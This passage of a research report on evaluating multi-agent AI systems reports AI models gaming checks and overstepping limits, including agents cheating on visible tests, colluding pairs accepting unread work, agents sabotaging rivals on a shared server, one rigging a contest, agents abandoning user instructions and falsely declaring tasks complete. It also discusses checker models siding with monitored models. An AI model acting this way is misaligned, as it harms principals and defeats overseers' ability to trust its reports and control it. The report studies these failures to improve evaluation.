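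A third of team members cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Vaid says this shows that cheating "emerges spontaneously", but a follow-up traced it to one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. With that sentence, 30 of 68 single agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in a team with an empty file and no such sentence. The effect of seeing a cheat is better established, because Vaid varied what the agents saw while keeping the task the same.

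Claude Opus 5.5 did not follow its teammates, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen the system accept a cheat. Warnings from honest agents also worked, though timing mattered. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated if the earlier cheat carried no label, and 82% cheated if the system had already accepted it.

In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem. Cheating carried over more readily within a single conversation. When agents moved on to a second problem with an empty file, 70% cheated if their first file had shown an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if it had also been empty. The gap almost disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes.

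In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) also found that an agent's memory of past episodes sustains the behaviour. In the experiment, two agents check each other's work, and each may accept it only after reading the complete record of what the other did. The record runs to at least 2,000 characters, but the agents can exchange only two rounds of 200-character messages, so following the rule means always rejecting. Correct verdicts earn a reward, so accepting usually earns more than rejecting. Cahyono counts an episode as collusive when both agents accept.

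The study saved 15 histories for each of three models once a pair had done this twice, and then restarted each history with one thing changed:

| Change | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues: both accept | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Agents learn that the reward has stopped: both accept | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward stops and one agent is new: old agent accepts | 73% | 99% | 56% |
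| Reward stops and one agent is new: new agent accepts | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward stops and both lose their memory: both accept | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Replacing one agent in a colluding pair did little to change the other agent's habit of colluding. If the reward continued, the new agent often started colluding too. Collusion returned within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs with GPT-6 Luna, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. It also returned in 69 of 90 runs where the new agent ran on a different model.

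This probably isn't collusion in the ordinary sense. Nobody in the game loses when both agents accept, and accepting a summary is a sensible response to a rule that nobody can satisfy, as Cahyono acknowledges. When the researcher removed the message limit and planted faulty work, the agents read the records and accepted only 2 of 135 faulty pieces, so they weren't covering for each other. The experiment does show that agents can keep breaking a rule together after the reason for breaking it is gone. A test with fresh agents would have missed this, because without a reward they never broke the rule.

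### Solidarity and oversight

Agents may also help one another because they care how the others are doing. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) define welfare regard as a tendency to take others' wellbeing into account for the others' own sake, not because they are useful. They looked for behaviour consistent with it in five models across seven settings. Claude Opus 4.8 showed the most overall and GPT-5.5 the least, but the order changed between settings. For example, Grok 4.3 almost never comforted another agent, yet it was the most willing to give up its own computing time for one.

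That last setting raises the same question as a cooperation rate, which is who is harmed when an agent cooperates. The agent has just enough computing time to finish its jobs before a deadline, and a second agent can't start unless the first gives some up. Giving up time is generous to the second agent, but it may harm the first agent's principal, who never agreed to it.

An agent's concern for other agents conflicts more directly with oversight. People keep AI systems under control by confining them, monitoring them, modifying them and shutting them down. If AI systems have welfare, each of these might harm them, so an agent that cares about other agents may have a motive to shield them from these measures. Safety methods that use one model to check another fail if the checker sides with the model it is checking. Claude and Gemini showed more regard for agents from their own model family,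 which is a reason to choose a checker from a different family.

Cassel and colleagues stress that nobody has yet shown a link between welfare regard and collusion in current models. Their evaluations can't separate real concern from behaviour that resembles it. They also saw no sabotage in the experiments where agents had to design potentially harmful tests of other models. Regard for others might also make agents safer, for example by preventing conflicts between them from escalating.

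A case from 2026 is suggestive but not conclusive. OpenAI agents that were supposed to work independently coordinated without permission, in a way that harmed another company. According to Cassel and colleagues, an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that agents joined in from "a general inclination to help their peers". But the agents may have seen themselves as parts of one group, in which case they weren't showing concern for others. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026), concludes more broadly that a group can lack safety properties that each of its members has. Testing agents one at a time can't rule out this kind of failure.

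### Private coordination that harms nobody

Some private exchanges between agents are harmless. In the task-allocation example, A and B could use a private channel to agree that A takes login and B takes search. They would avoid a clash, the team would get its full 35 points, and nobody would lose. Anderson also warns against treating collusion as the only danger, since agents that can't coordinate may duplicate work or fight each other.

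Nakamura and colleagues tested a monitor that read the private channel and reported suspicious messages to the whole team. When pairs were instructed to favour themselves, the monitor cut the coalition advantage from 3.80 to 0.42. But it was instructed to flag any private agreement about who takes which task, whatever the effect on others, so it would also have flagged A and B's harmless agreement. The researchers don't report how the monitor affected the team's total score, which an evaluator would need to know before using it.

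The original comparison has a similar gap, which the researchers acknowledge. A private channel gives two agents secrecy, but it also gives them more room to talk. A control could separate the two effects by giving the same pair an extra channel that everyone can read. If the pair gains as much with the open channel as with the private one, secrecy isn't the cause.

Evaluators should judge coordination by how it affects those who aren't part of it. They can run the same tasks with and without the private channel and compare the payoffs of members, non-members and principals separately. If the members gain and nobody else loses, the coordination is harmless by either definition, even if the messages sound secretive. If somebody else loses, the messages help to show whether the agents planned it, which affects the remedy. Monitoring the channel can stop a plan, but it can't stop two agents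 from each taking the best task without communicating.

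## Check consensus and coordination scores against results

A group of agents can agree completely, harm nobody outside the group and still fail at its task. Evaluations that count agreement, merged code or settled conflicts can miss this failure, because those counts can rise while the result gets no better.

### How a debate ends

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, ran four-round multi-agent debates between Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B. In each debate, the agents first answered the same question alone. In each later round, they saw a summary of everyone's reasoning and confidence from the previous round and could change their answers.

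The designer has to decide when the debate stops. Some systems run a fixed number of rounds and then take a majority vote. Others use consensus stopping, which ends the debate as soon as all the agents give the same answer. Consensus stopping is fast, because the agents in these tests usually agreed in the first or second round, but it treats every unanimous answer as equally reliable.

### Consensus rate, accuracy and accuracy given consensus

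The consensus rate is the share of questions on which all agents end with the same answer, right or wrong. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the group answers correctly. The group's answer is usually decided by majority vote. Accuracy given consensus is the share of unanimous answers that are right.

Suppose three agents answer 100 questions, debate them and answer again:

| | Before debate | After debate |
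|---|---|---|
| Unanimous and right | 54 | 72 |
| Unanimous and wrong | 6 | 24 |
| Split, majority right | 22 | 2 |
| Split, majority wrong | 18 | 2 |
| **Consensus rate** | 60% | 96% |
| **Accuracy** | 76% | 74% |
| **Accuracy given consensus** | 90% | 75% |

The debate made 36 split votes unanimous, but half of those new agreements were wrong. This matters most when people review only the questions that agents disagree on. After the debate, reviewers would check 4 questions instead of 40 and miss 24 errors instead of 6.

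Real groups show a similar pattern. *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues, 2026) gave 1,272 medical exam questions to groups of three agents running on the same model. Each agent analysed the question alone and voted, then read a short report combining the three analyses and voted again.

| Model | Consensus rate | Accuracy given consensus | Unanimous and wrong | Accuracy |
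|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 81.2% → 96.8% | 89.9% → 84.5% | 8.2% → 15.0% | 84.1% → 83.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 90.3% → 96.1% | 94.0% → 92.0% | 5.4% → 7.7% | 90.7% → 90.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.8% → 83.7% | 79.9% → 70.9% | 11.2% → 24.3% | 66.5% → 67.1% |

Accuracy barely changed for any of the three models, while unanimous errors became more common for all of them. Low agreement also became a less reliable sign of error. Before the consultation, a randomly chosen wrong answer had less agreement than a randomly chosen right one 67% to 69% of the time, counting ties as half. Afterwards, this fell to 54% to 57%, where chance is 50%.

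The first votes still helped predict whether a unanimous final answer was right. These answers were right 81% to 94% of the time when the agents had agreed from the start, and 58% to 63% of the time when they had begun with a two-to-one split. If a system saves only the final votes, evaluators can't distinguish these cases.

### How groups come to agree on errors

Wang and colleagues ran their debates on 4,158 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice benchmark. The agents disagreed at first on 1,963 of them, and 469 of these (23.9%) ended with all the agents agreeing on a wrong answer. The share was 34.8% in law and 12.1% in mathematics. Of the 2,195 questions on which the agents agreed from the start, 117 (5.3%) ended with a unanimous wrong answer.

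These figures show that unanimity after a dispute is much weaker evidence of a correct answer than immediate unanimity. They don't show that debate caused the errors. Disputed questions are harder, and debate followed by a vote was more accurate than the other methods tested, including a vote without debate.

The researchers propose a filter called conformal social choice. Each agent gives a probability for every option, and the system averages these probabilities. It then keeps every option whose average is above a threshold, which it sets using separate questions so that the right answer is kept about 95% of the time. If only one option is left, the system acts on it; otherwise it refers the question to a person.

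In the final round, the filter left more than one option in 81.9% of the unanimous errors, but also in 31.9% of the correct unanimous answers. A reviewer would have to check nearly 1,600 unanimous answers to catch about 480 errors. Results also varied widely by subject. In law the filter flagged nearly everything, right or wrong, and in mathematics it caught only 4 of 35 unanimous errors. A simpler rule, which flags any question where the leading option's average probability is below 95%, did about as well overall.

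Agents converge on wrong answers because they give way to the majority whether or not they are right, which also makes agreement a worse warning sign. In the medical study, an agent that alone held the right answer switched to the majority's wrong one in 59% to 72% of cases. Dissenters who were wrong joined the majority only slightly more often, in 63% to 78% of cases. When Nguyen and colleagues simulated a group in which only the wrong dissenters switched, agreement rose just as much but remained about as good a warning sign as before the consultation.

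*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) traced the same process in groups of three identical small models. When a group began split two to one and ended unanimous, the final answer matched the initial majority in 73% to 83% of cases. The paper compared debate with a control in which agents reconsidered their own answers for the same number of rounds without seeing anyone else's. Debate produced 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more unanimous errors than this control. It improved accuracy over the initial vote by only about one point, and for one of the three models even that gain was uncertain.

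They also estimated how many independent opinions a group of three is worth. If ρ is the correlation between the agents' being right or wrong on the same question, the number of effective voters is

3 ÷ (1 + 2ρ).

Three agents count as three voters if their errors are unrelated (ρ = 0) and as one if they are always right or wrong together (ρ = 1). On questions where the agents initially disagreed, the debating agents counted as 1.02 to 1.07 voters after twelve rounds, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for agents that reconsidered alone. A low number means that the agents' agreement shouldn't count as three separate confirmations. It isn't bad in itself, since three agents that all learn the right answer from one of them also count as one voter.

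Reading the debate may not reveal whether an agent had good reasons to switch, because much of the reasoning in the transcript came after the decision. The researchers made agents answer before writing any reasoning of their own. With Qwen3.5-9B, 65.4% of the answers that changed in debates had already changed at that point, compared with 22.3% when agents reconsidered alone.

Agents can also agree on an answer for incompatible reasons. *The Consistency Illusion* (Wang and Yang, 2026) gives an example in which three agents correctly choose the drug atropine for a slow heartbeat, but their explanations of how it works all contradict one another. The consensus rate and accuracy are both perfect, yet at least two of the explanations must be wrong.

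Keeping agents apart doesn't remove the problem, because they may share the same blind spots. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined questions on which eight first-round answers all matched. It reports that 13.4% to 22.3% of these unanimous answers were wrong on three medical benchmarks, and 79.0% were wrong on a harder, expert-level one. An instruction to play devil's advocate overturned none of 746 unanimous answers. Showing retrieved counter-evidence to the models overturned 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong answers, but also 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones.

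### The baseline can reverse the conclusion

Designers can raise or lower agreement just by describing how agents relate to one another. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (August 2026), Shen, Shang and colleagues told three different open-weight models either to follow one another's lead or to resist it, then had them debate 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions. The table covers the questions on which the models initially disagreed.

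| | Told to resist | Told to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Ended in consensus | 33.8% | 76.9% |
| Ended in correct consensus | 22.6% | 44.9% |
| Ended in wrong consensus | 11.2% | 32.0% |
| Accuracy given consensus | 66.9% | 58.4% |

Wrong consensus nearly tripled, but correct consensus doubled, and accuracy over all 1,000 questions went up. Following one another was therefore better than resisting one another. But across two teams, two benchmarks and three kinds of relationship, friendly instructions gave lower accuracy than the ordinary prompt, with no mention of relationships, in 10 of 12 comparisons. An evaluator who had tested only the two extremes would have recommended an instruction that usually makes the system worse.

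Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) ran groups of ten copies of a small model for three rounds in *The Cost of Consensus*. Their baseline was agents that reconsidered alone. They measured agreement as the average share of agents that gave the most common answer.

| Model and benchmark | Agreement, alone | Agreement, debate | Accuracy, alone | Accuracy, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, science and logic | 81.7% | 90.1% | 66.7% | 60.7% |
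| Llama-3.1-8B, science and logic | 64.0% | 79.6% | 47.7% | 45.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B, mathematics | 55.2% | 42.3% | 48.3% | 20.7% |

Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and never did better than reconsidering alone, though the difference for Llama is within the margin of error. Ministral is an exception to the general pattern. Debate lowered both its agreement and its accuracy, so lower agreement isn't a sign of good debate either. At least one of the ten agents had the right answer in 53.0% of cases, but the group chose it in only 20.7%.

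### When agreement is the goal

When a task has no right answer and the goal is agreement, the consensus rate is close to a direct measure of success. For example, if several agents need to pick a file format or a unit of measurement, any reasonable choice may work as long as they all make the same one. Shen and colleagues make a similar point about questions of opinion, where consensus can be the outcome a designer wants.

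Even then, some conventions are better than others. A group may agree on a format that one member's principal can't use, or settle on a slow method because the first agent proposed it. An evaluator can compare the chosen convention with the best available one and check who is worse off under it.

Other tasks require agents to make different choices. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch of a shared codebase the same name, "mvp-game-loop". A consensus rate would treat this as partial success, even though agents need different names to keep their branches separate.

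Agents that simulate people should agree with each other as often as people do. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) treats excess agreement as an error for this reason. If a human jury would split, a simulated jury that votes unanimously is a bad model of it, whatever verdict it reaches.

### Merged code and poor games

Scores for teamwork raise the same problem as scores for agreement. The August 2026 Anthropic report that describes the pricing experiment also describes one in which groups of 10 to 80 agents had twelve hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the group shared a forum and a code repository. Anthropic tracked the share of proposed code changes that the agents merged into the main version, and how much of the code in each agent's files came from other agents.

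With 80 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 groups proposed 876 changes and Opus 4.6 groups proposed 980, but they merged few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview groups merged most of their changes, but "only by hardly working together at all". Each agent mostly kept to its own files, so there was little to conflict over. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a lot of shared code.

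Working in separate files can be a sensible way to divide a project, so little sharing isn't necessarily a fault. But a high merge rate doesn't show that the parts fit together. The games were poor whichever model built them. They didn't run at human speed, their interfaces were baffling and they were very hard to learn. Telling the agents to take specialised roles, or to obey one agent as chief executive, made little difference.

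Sonnet 5 scored well on both teamwork measures, but its games were also poor. Anthropic attributes this to the models' poor taste in games and their need for human direction. If that is right, coordination may not have been the main obstacle, and improving either score further might not have helped players. Testing this would require a separate measure of the games, such as whether people can finish a level.

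### Facts that a group holds but doesn't use

A group can also cooperate politely and still fail to use information its members have. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks. Suppose four agents must choose between two job candidates. All of them know the same three points in favour of candidate A, and each knows a different point in favour of candidate B. Each agent sees three points for A and one for B, but together they have three for A and four for B. They will choose correctly only if each agent shares the point that only it knows and they take each other's facts seriously.

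Anthropic ran 400 such decisions for each model, with groups of four choosing between two options in areas such as hiring and investment. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups running on the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected from chance. A single agent that held all the facts scored close to 100%, so most of the errors came from dividing the facts among agents.

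*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) shows one way this happens, in an experiment on a much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B. In a version with five agents and four options, groups chose correctly 18.2% of the time, while one agent with all the evidence scored 92.5%. All five agents mentioned all their private facts in only 6% of cases. When the researcher replaced the agents' messages with messages about other questions, the score rose to 24.8%, about what guessing would give, so the real discussion had drawn the groups towards the wrong option.

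This differs from the test in which o3 withheld information it could have shared without penalty. Agents in a hidden-profile group may be willing to help but not realise that a fact matters, or they may mention it and then follow the majority. A consensus rate can't show which of these happened. An evaluator can check whether each decisive fact appears in the conversation and whether anyone changes their vote afterwards.

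### A truce is not the same as serving everyone

Some conflicts between agents come from their principals. Anthropic gave three copies of the same model access to one server and told each to rewrite its software in a different programming language. At first, none knew the others existed. Over four hours, agents running on every model Anthropic tested began to sabotage one another. They disabled rivals' accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rivals' programs, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work.

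Anthropic sorted 120 runs per model by how the conflict ended: by force, by all but one agent giving up, by a truce, or not at all. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Ending the sabotage benefited all three principals, who would otherwise have had a server nobody could use.

But the "truce" label covers very different outcomes. In many truces, the agents removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked a person to step in. In several Mythos 5 runs, they instead held a contest to see which programming language performed best. In one of these, the agent working in Rust looked for tests that seemed neutral but would favour Rust. The other two agents accepted the result and dropped their users' instructions.

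The instructions were incompatible, so no outcome could have given every principal what it asked for. This makes it more important who chose between them. A run counts as a truce whether the agents stop and refer the conflict to people or settle it with their own contest, but only the first leaves the decision with their principals. The label also doesn't show how much damage came first. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, the agents reached a truce only after one had locked the others out. An evaluation should record the damage, whether the agents repaired it, and whether each principal learned of the conflict and agreed to the settlement.

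### Finished tasks that hide wasted work

Task completion is a better measure than friendliness or agreement, but agents can complete a task while coordinating poorly. Collab-Overcooked is a simulated kitchen in which two agents prepare dishes together. *Beyond Task Success* extends it with layouts in which either agent could finish the dish alone, so working together helps only if it saves effort. Across three model families, high success rates often came with repeated actions, late or ignored requests, and corrections from an automatic checker. Results also depended strongly on which model took which role.

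Suppose one agent can deliver a dish in 20 steps, and a pair takes 25 because the two get in each other's way. Both have a success rate of 100%, even though adding the second agent slowed delivery. *Theory of Scene* (2026) had the same problem with success rate in another version of the kitchen, where every method delivered the dish in almost every run. It counted dishes delivered within 50 steps instead, which did separate the methods.

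Evaluators also shouldn't let the agents decide whether the task is finished. In one example from *PARLEY* (2026), two agents had to make their grids identical. A checking tool reported one remaining difference, but both agents declared that the grids matched and blamed an error in the tool.

### Compare the group with simpler alternatives

A group's score is hard to interpret without knowing what a simpler arrangement would have achieved. Three controls answer different questions:

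| Control | What it tests |
|---|---|
| One agent with all the information | How much the group loses by dividing information or work |
| Independent agents with a vote | Whether communication adds anything to having several answers |
| Equal compute | Whether a gain comes from coordination or from spending more |

The single agent used for comparison should be able to do the task. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) uses tasks that are trivial for one agent with all the information and measures how much worse a pair does when each agent sees only part of it. Because the tasks are easy, most of the gap must come from coordination. The single agent is a useful benchmark but not always a real alternative, because the information may have been divided for privacy or security.

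A system with several agents also has several chances to find the right answer, even if the agents never communicate. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine published studies of multi-agent systems. The communicating group beat a single answer from one agent in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared when the baseline was a vote over several independent answers. Most of those 53 advantages were already within the margin of error, and six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so the proportion may not hold for the field as a whole.

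Using the same number of agents doesn't equalize compute, because debating agents also use tokens to read one another's messages. In the same researcher's test, a debate among five agents over three rounds took 15 model calls but used as many tokens as about 22 independent answers. The debate scored 56.7% on MMLU-Pro, while a vote over 16 independent answers scored 58.1% with fewer tokens. The difference in scores is well within the margin of error.

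The researcher gives a useful rule for unequal budgets. A group has to beat a baseline that used at least as much compute to show that communication helps, but a baseline that did as well with no more compute than the group is enough to argue that it doesn't. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) shows why the baseline's compute matters. Across 23 small models, debate beat a single agent by 3.3 to 6.6 points on three of four tasks, but had no advantage over a majority vote among nine independent answers on the same budget.

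Most of these comparisons give every agent the same question and evidence, so the agents have little to tell one another. Communication can help more when agents hold different facts, can check answers with an outside tool, or run on models that make different mistakes.

Coordination can help agents decide where to look. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 software projects for security flaws while sharing findings on a forum. Running on Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens (about 9.9 per million), while independent agents found 21 with 6.5 million (about 3.2 per million). But Anthropic had told the independent agents to search only the core code, and about half of the flaws the group found were outside it. Within the core code, Anthropic judged the two methods comparable per token. The two methods found only 12 of the same flaws, so a security team would have gained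 from running both.

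## Choose a measure of welfare and a baseline

Replacing a cooperation rate with a welfare score takes four decisions: whose welfare to count, what to measure for each party, how to combine the measurements, and what to compare the result with. Any of them can change which system looks best. Suppose a test with two agents and one outsider can end in three ways:

| Outcome | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Outsider |
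|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 25 | 5 | 2 |
| C | 12 | 12 | 4 |

### Who counts

If all three parties count equally, B has the highest total (32), followed by A (30) and C (28). If only the agents count, B still has the highest total (30), followed by C (24) and A (20). Leaving out the outsider moves A from second place to last.

Most agents act for a principal, so the agents' columns should normally show their principals' payoffs. Counting both an agent's points and the profit those points represent would count the same gain twice. An agent's score can also differ from its principal's result. In Anthropic's server experiment, points for settling the conflict would not have measured what users lost when their agents stopped following instructions.

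Some studies exclude a party's welfare by assumption. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) sets the value of a response to a user equal to the price the user pays, so users never gain or lose, and welfare is the bidders' gains plus the auctioneer's revenue. This simplifies the analysis of the auction, but the result can't show whether the market serves users well.

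Looking at only one side's payoff can also reverse a conclusion. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, paired models with recorded moves from human players in a game about dividing disks on a board. Both sides lost points for each disk they assigned differently. With a "cooperative" prompt, the small model GPT-oss-20B averaged 29.9 points and the human side 18.1. With a "saliency" prompt, about choosing what stands out to people, the model averaged 24.3 and the human side 26.4. The cooperative prompt was better for the model, but the saliency prompt gave the higher total, 50.7 against 48.0.

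### What to measure

Most tests of AI agents measure points rather than welfare. A language model that ends a public goods game with 32 tokens can't spend them, and nobody else receives them. The points only represent what a person or organisation would gain in a similar real situation, and the test's designers decide how much each result is worth.

Experiments with people can give points real value. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) note in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* that earlier experiments paid human players in proportion to the resources they collected. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024), an AI planner divided money from a common pool among human players, who chose how much to return and kept the rest.

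Money is easier to interpret than points, but an extra $10 matters more to some people than to others, and a sum of money may leave out lost privacy or time. The most direct approach is to record results for people, such as whether a customer received a refund or a patient got the right treatment. Evaluators often have to use a measurable substitute, such as waiting time. Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Welfarist Control Design* that people can't misreport a measured quantity to get a better deal, but it may rank outcomes differently than the people affected would.

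### How to combine the payoffs

The simplest rule adds the payoffs. Nash welfare, also common, multiplies them, and evaluators often take the root of the product (the cube root for three parties) to return to the original units. The worst-off rule uses only the lowest payoff. An inequality index measures how far apart the payoffs are. The best-known index, the Gini coefficient, is the average gap between two parties' payoffs divided by twice the average payoff. The table uses 1 minus the Gini coefficient, so a higher number means more equality.

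| Rule | A | B | C | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 30 | 32 | 28 | B |
| Nash welfare (product) | 1,000 | 250 | 576 | A |
| Nash welfare (cube root) | 10.0 | 6.3 | 8.3 | A |
| Worst-off party | 10 | 2 | 4 | A |
| Equality (1 − Gini) | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.81 | A |

The sum ignores how the parties share the total. Endriss (2010), in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division*, gives the example of two agents who could have 101 and 0, or 50 each. The sum ranks the first division higher. The worst-off rule ignores everyone except the party with the least. It would rank A above an outcome that gave both agents 1,000 and the outsider 9.

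Nash welfare falls between the two. Doubling anyone's payoff doubles the product, so raising the outsider in B from 2 to 4 improves the score as much as raising agent 1 from 25 to 50. Nash welfare also distinguishes between the two public goods groups in the first section that had the same total. The fourth root of the product is 24 for the group with 16, 16, 36 and 36 tokens and 26 for the group with 26 each.

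An inequality index does not measure welfare by itself. An outcome of (3, 3, 3) is perfectly equal, so it scores better than C on such an index even though all three parties are worse off. Hall and colleagues show that the Gini coefficient and several other indices can rank one outcome above another that is better for everyone. One remedy is to multiply the average payoff by 1 minus the Gini coefficient, which gives 10 for A, 5.6 for B and 7.6 for C.

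### Comparing one party's gain with another's

Adding payoffs assumes that a unit of payoff is worth the same to everyone. In the example, B has the highest total if a unit for the outsider counts for less than 1.25 times a unit for an agent, and A does if it counts for more. An evaluator who isn't sure whether the right weight is above or below 1.25 shouldn't rely on the sum to choose between A and B.

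People have long doubted whether comparing one individual's welfare with another's makes sense. Endriss accepts that someone may prefer chocolate to strawberries, but questions whether one person's liking for chocolate can exceed another's liking for pumpkin pie. However, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that without such comparisons, the ways to combine people's preferences are limited. As Hall and colleagues summarise his theorem, if we know only how each individual ranks three or more outcomes, no rule for combining these rankings can meet three conditions together: it follows any unanimous preference, its ranking of two outcomes doesn't depend on other outcomes, and no individual dictates the result.

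Amartya Sen showed that more rules become available once some comparisons are possible. John Harsanyi derived a weighted sum from assumptions about rational choice under uncertainty, with comparisons between people entering through the weights. John Rawls proposed giving priority to the worst off, which requires knowing who they are but not how much worse off they are. Hall and colleagues connect each rule to the comparisons that justify it:

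| What the evaluator can compare | Rule this supports |
|---|---|
| Who is worse off, but not by how much | Worst-off party |
| The size of different parties' gains and losses | Sum, with weights if needed |
| Each party's own gains from a fixed baseline, but not gains between parties | Nash welfare |
| Both how well off the parties are and how much they gain | Average adjusted for inequality |

Shilov, Elokda and colleagues (2025) warn in *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control* that designers often assume full comparability without realising it. They also suggest that someone who wants to use a particular rule can first collect the information that would justify it.

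### Where Nash welfare puts its zero

Nash welfare requires a zero point but no common unit. It comes from John Nash's work on bargaining, in which two players receive fixed payoffs, called the disagreement point, if they fail to agree on an outcome. According to *Nash's bargaining problem and the scale-invariant Hirsch citation index* (2023), Nash's solution is the outcome with the largest product of payoffs when the disagreement point is zero. Measuring one player's payoffs in cents instead of dollars multiplies every product by 100, so the best outcome stays the same.

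Moving the zero can change it. This table calculates Nash welfare for the three outcomes with three different zero points:

| Zero point (agent 1, agent 2, outsider) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1,000 | 250 | 576 |
| 10, 5, 2 (each party's lowest payoff) | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| 8, 8, 0 (what each might have without the interaction) | 40 | Undefined | 64 |

A is best in the first row and C is best in the others. In the last row, B leaves agent 2 below its zero point, and the product is meaningless when a party has a loss. For example, two losses would multiply to a positive number. This problem doesn't arise in Nash's setting, because a player who would lose can refuse the deal. An outsider can't refuse, so an evaluation that includes harm to outsiders may have no suitable zero point for them.

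The worst-off rule also depends on where zero is set. Suppose the outsider has savings of 100 in all three outcomes and the evaluator includes them in the outsider's total. C then has the highest minimum, 12. The sum rises by 100 in every outcome, so B still has the highest sum.

### Choose what to compare the result with

A total such as 3,037.5 means little without a baseline. An evaluator can turn it into a normalised score:

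(W − baseline) ÷ (best − baseline),

where W is the welfare reached and "best" is the highest welfare achievable. A score of 0 means that the group did no better than the baseline, and 1 means that it did as well as possible.

The baseline can be what happens with no interaction, or the equilibrium that self-interested agents would reach. In the drinks market from the section on pricing, the cartel's total was 3,037.5 and the best achievable total was 4,050. The cartel's score depends on the baseline:

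| Baseline | Its total | Cartel's score |
|---|---|---|
| No trade | 0 | 0.75 |
| Both sellers charge 40 | 3,600 | −1.25 |

Both scores are correct, because the market with a cartel is much better than no market and much worse than one in which the sellers compete. The second comparison is the relevant one for judging whether the agents' coordination did any good.

Identifying the best achievable welfare also takes care. CoopEval puts full cooperation at the top of its scale, which works only when full cooperation is best. In the public goods game that harms outsiders, full cooperation is the worst possible outcome, but the same scale would give it a perfect score of (48 − 80) ÷ (48 − 80) = 1.

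Normalising each party's payoff separately also allows an outcome nobody would choose to change the ranking. If each party's lowest payoff in the three outcomes becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1, the sums are 1.71 for A, 1.00 for B and 1.38 for C. Suppose a fourth outcome, (0, 0, −90), is added. The outsider's scale now runs from −90 to 10, so the differences between 10, 2 and 4 almost disappear. The sums become 2.23 for A, 2.34 for B and 2.42 for C, and A drops from first to last. Hall and colleagues give a similar example and warn that a designer could use such irrelevant options to manipulate a ranking.

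### The price of anarchy

Economists and computer scientists often compare the best achievable welfare with an equilibrium by dividing one by the other:

price of anarchy = best achievable welfare ÷ welfare in the worst equilibrium.

Regret expresses a similar gap as a difference rather than a ratio. *Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies* (2026) also defines the price of stability, which uses the best equilibrium where the price of anarchy uses the worst. In CoopEval's one-shot prisoner's dilemma, both prices are 4 ÷ 2 = 2. If the game repeats and another round is likely enough, joint cooperation also becomes an equilibrium. The price of stability then falls to 1, while the price of anarchy stays at 2 because permanent defection is still an equilibrium.

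In the four-agent public goods game, the price of anarchy is 128 ÷ 80 = 1.6, the same as the multiplier. It is a property of the game, so it stays the same whether the agents contribute everything or nothing.

The price of anarchy depends heavily on whose welfare is included. If the two drinks sellers can charge only 55 or 40, their best joint profit is 2,025 and their joint profit in equilibrium is 1,800. The price of anarchy is therefore 1.125 when only sellers are included, and competition looks like a failure to coordinate. When buyers are included too, the equilibrium has the highest total welfare available, so the price of anarchy is 1.

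The price of anarchy, when computed from total payoffs, can also depend on arbitrary units. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (Shilov, Nax and Bolognani, 2026) gives an example whose figures fit a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1. Joint cooperation gives each player 3 and joint defection gives each 2, so the price of anarchy is 6 ÷ 4, or 1.5. Multiplying one player's payoffs by 3 doesn't change what either player should do. But the highest total is now 13, reached when that player defects against a cooperator, and the price of anarchy becomes 13 ÷ 8, or 1.625. If welfare is instead the product of the payoffs (Nash welfare), the ratio is 9 ÷ 4 both before and after the change, and joint cooperation remains the best outcome.

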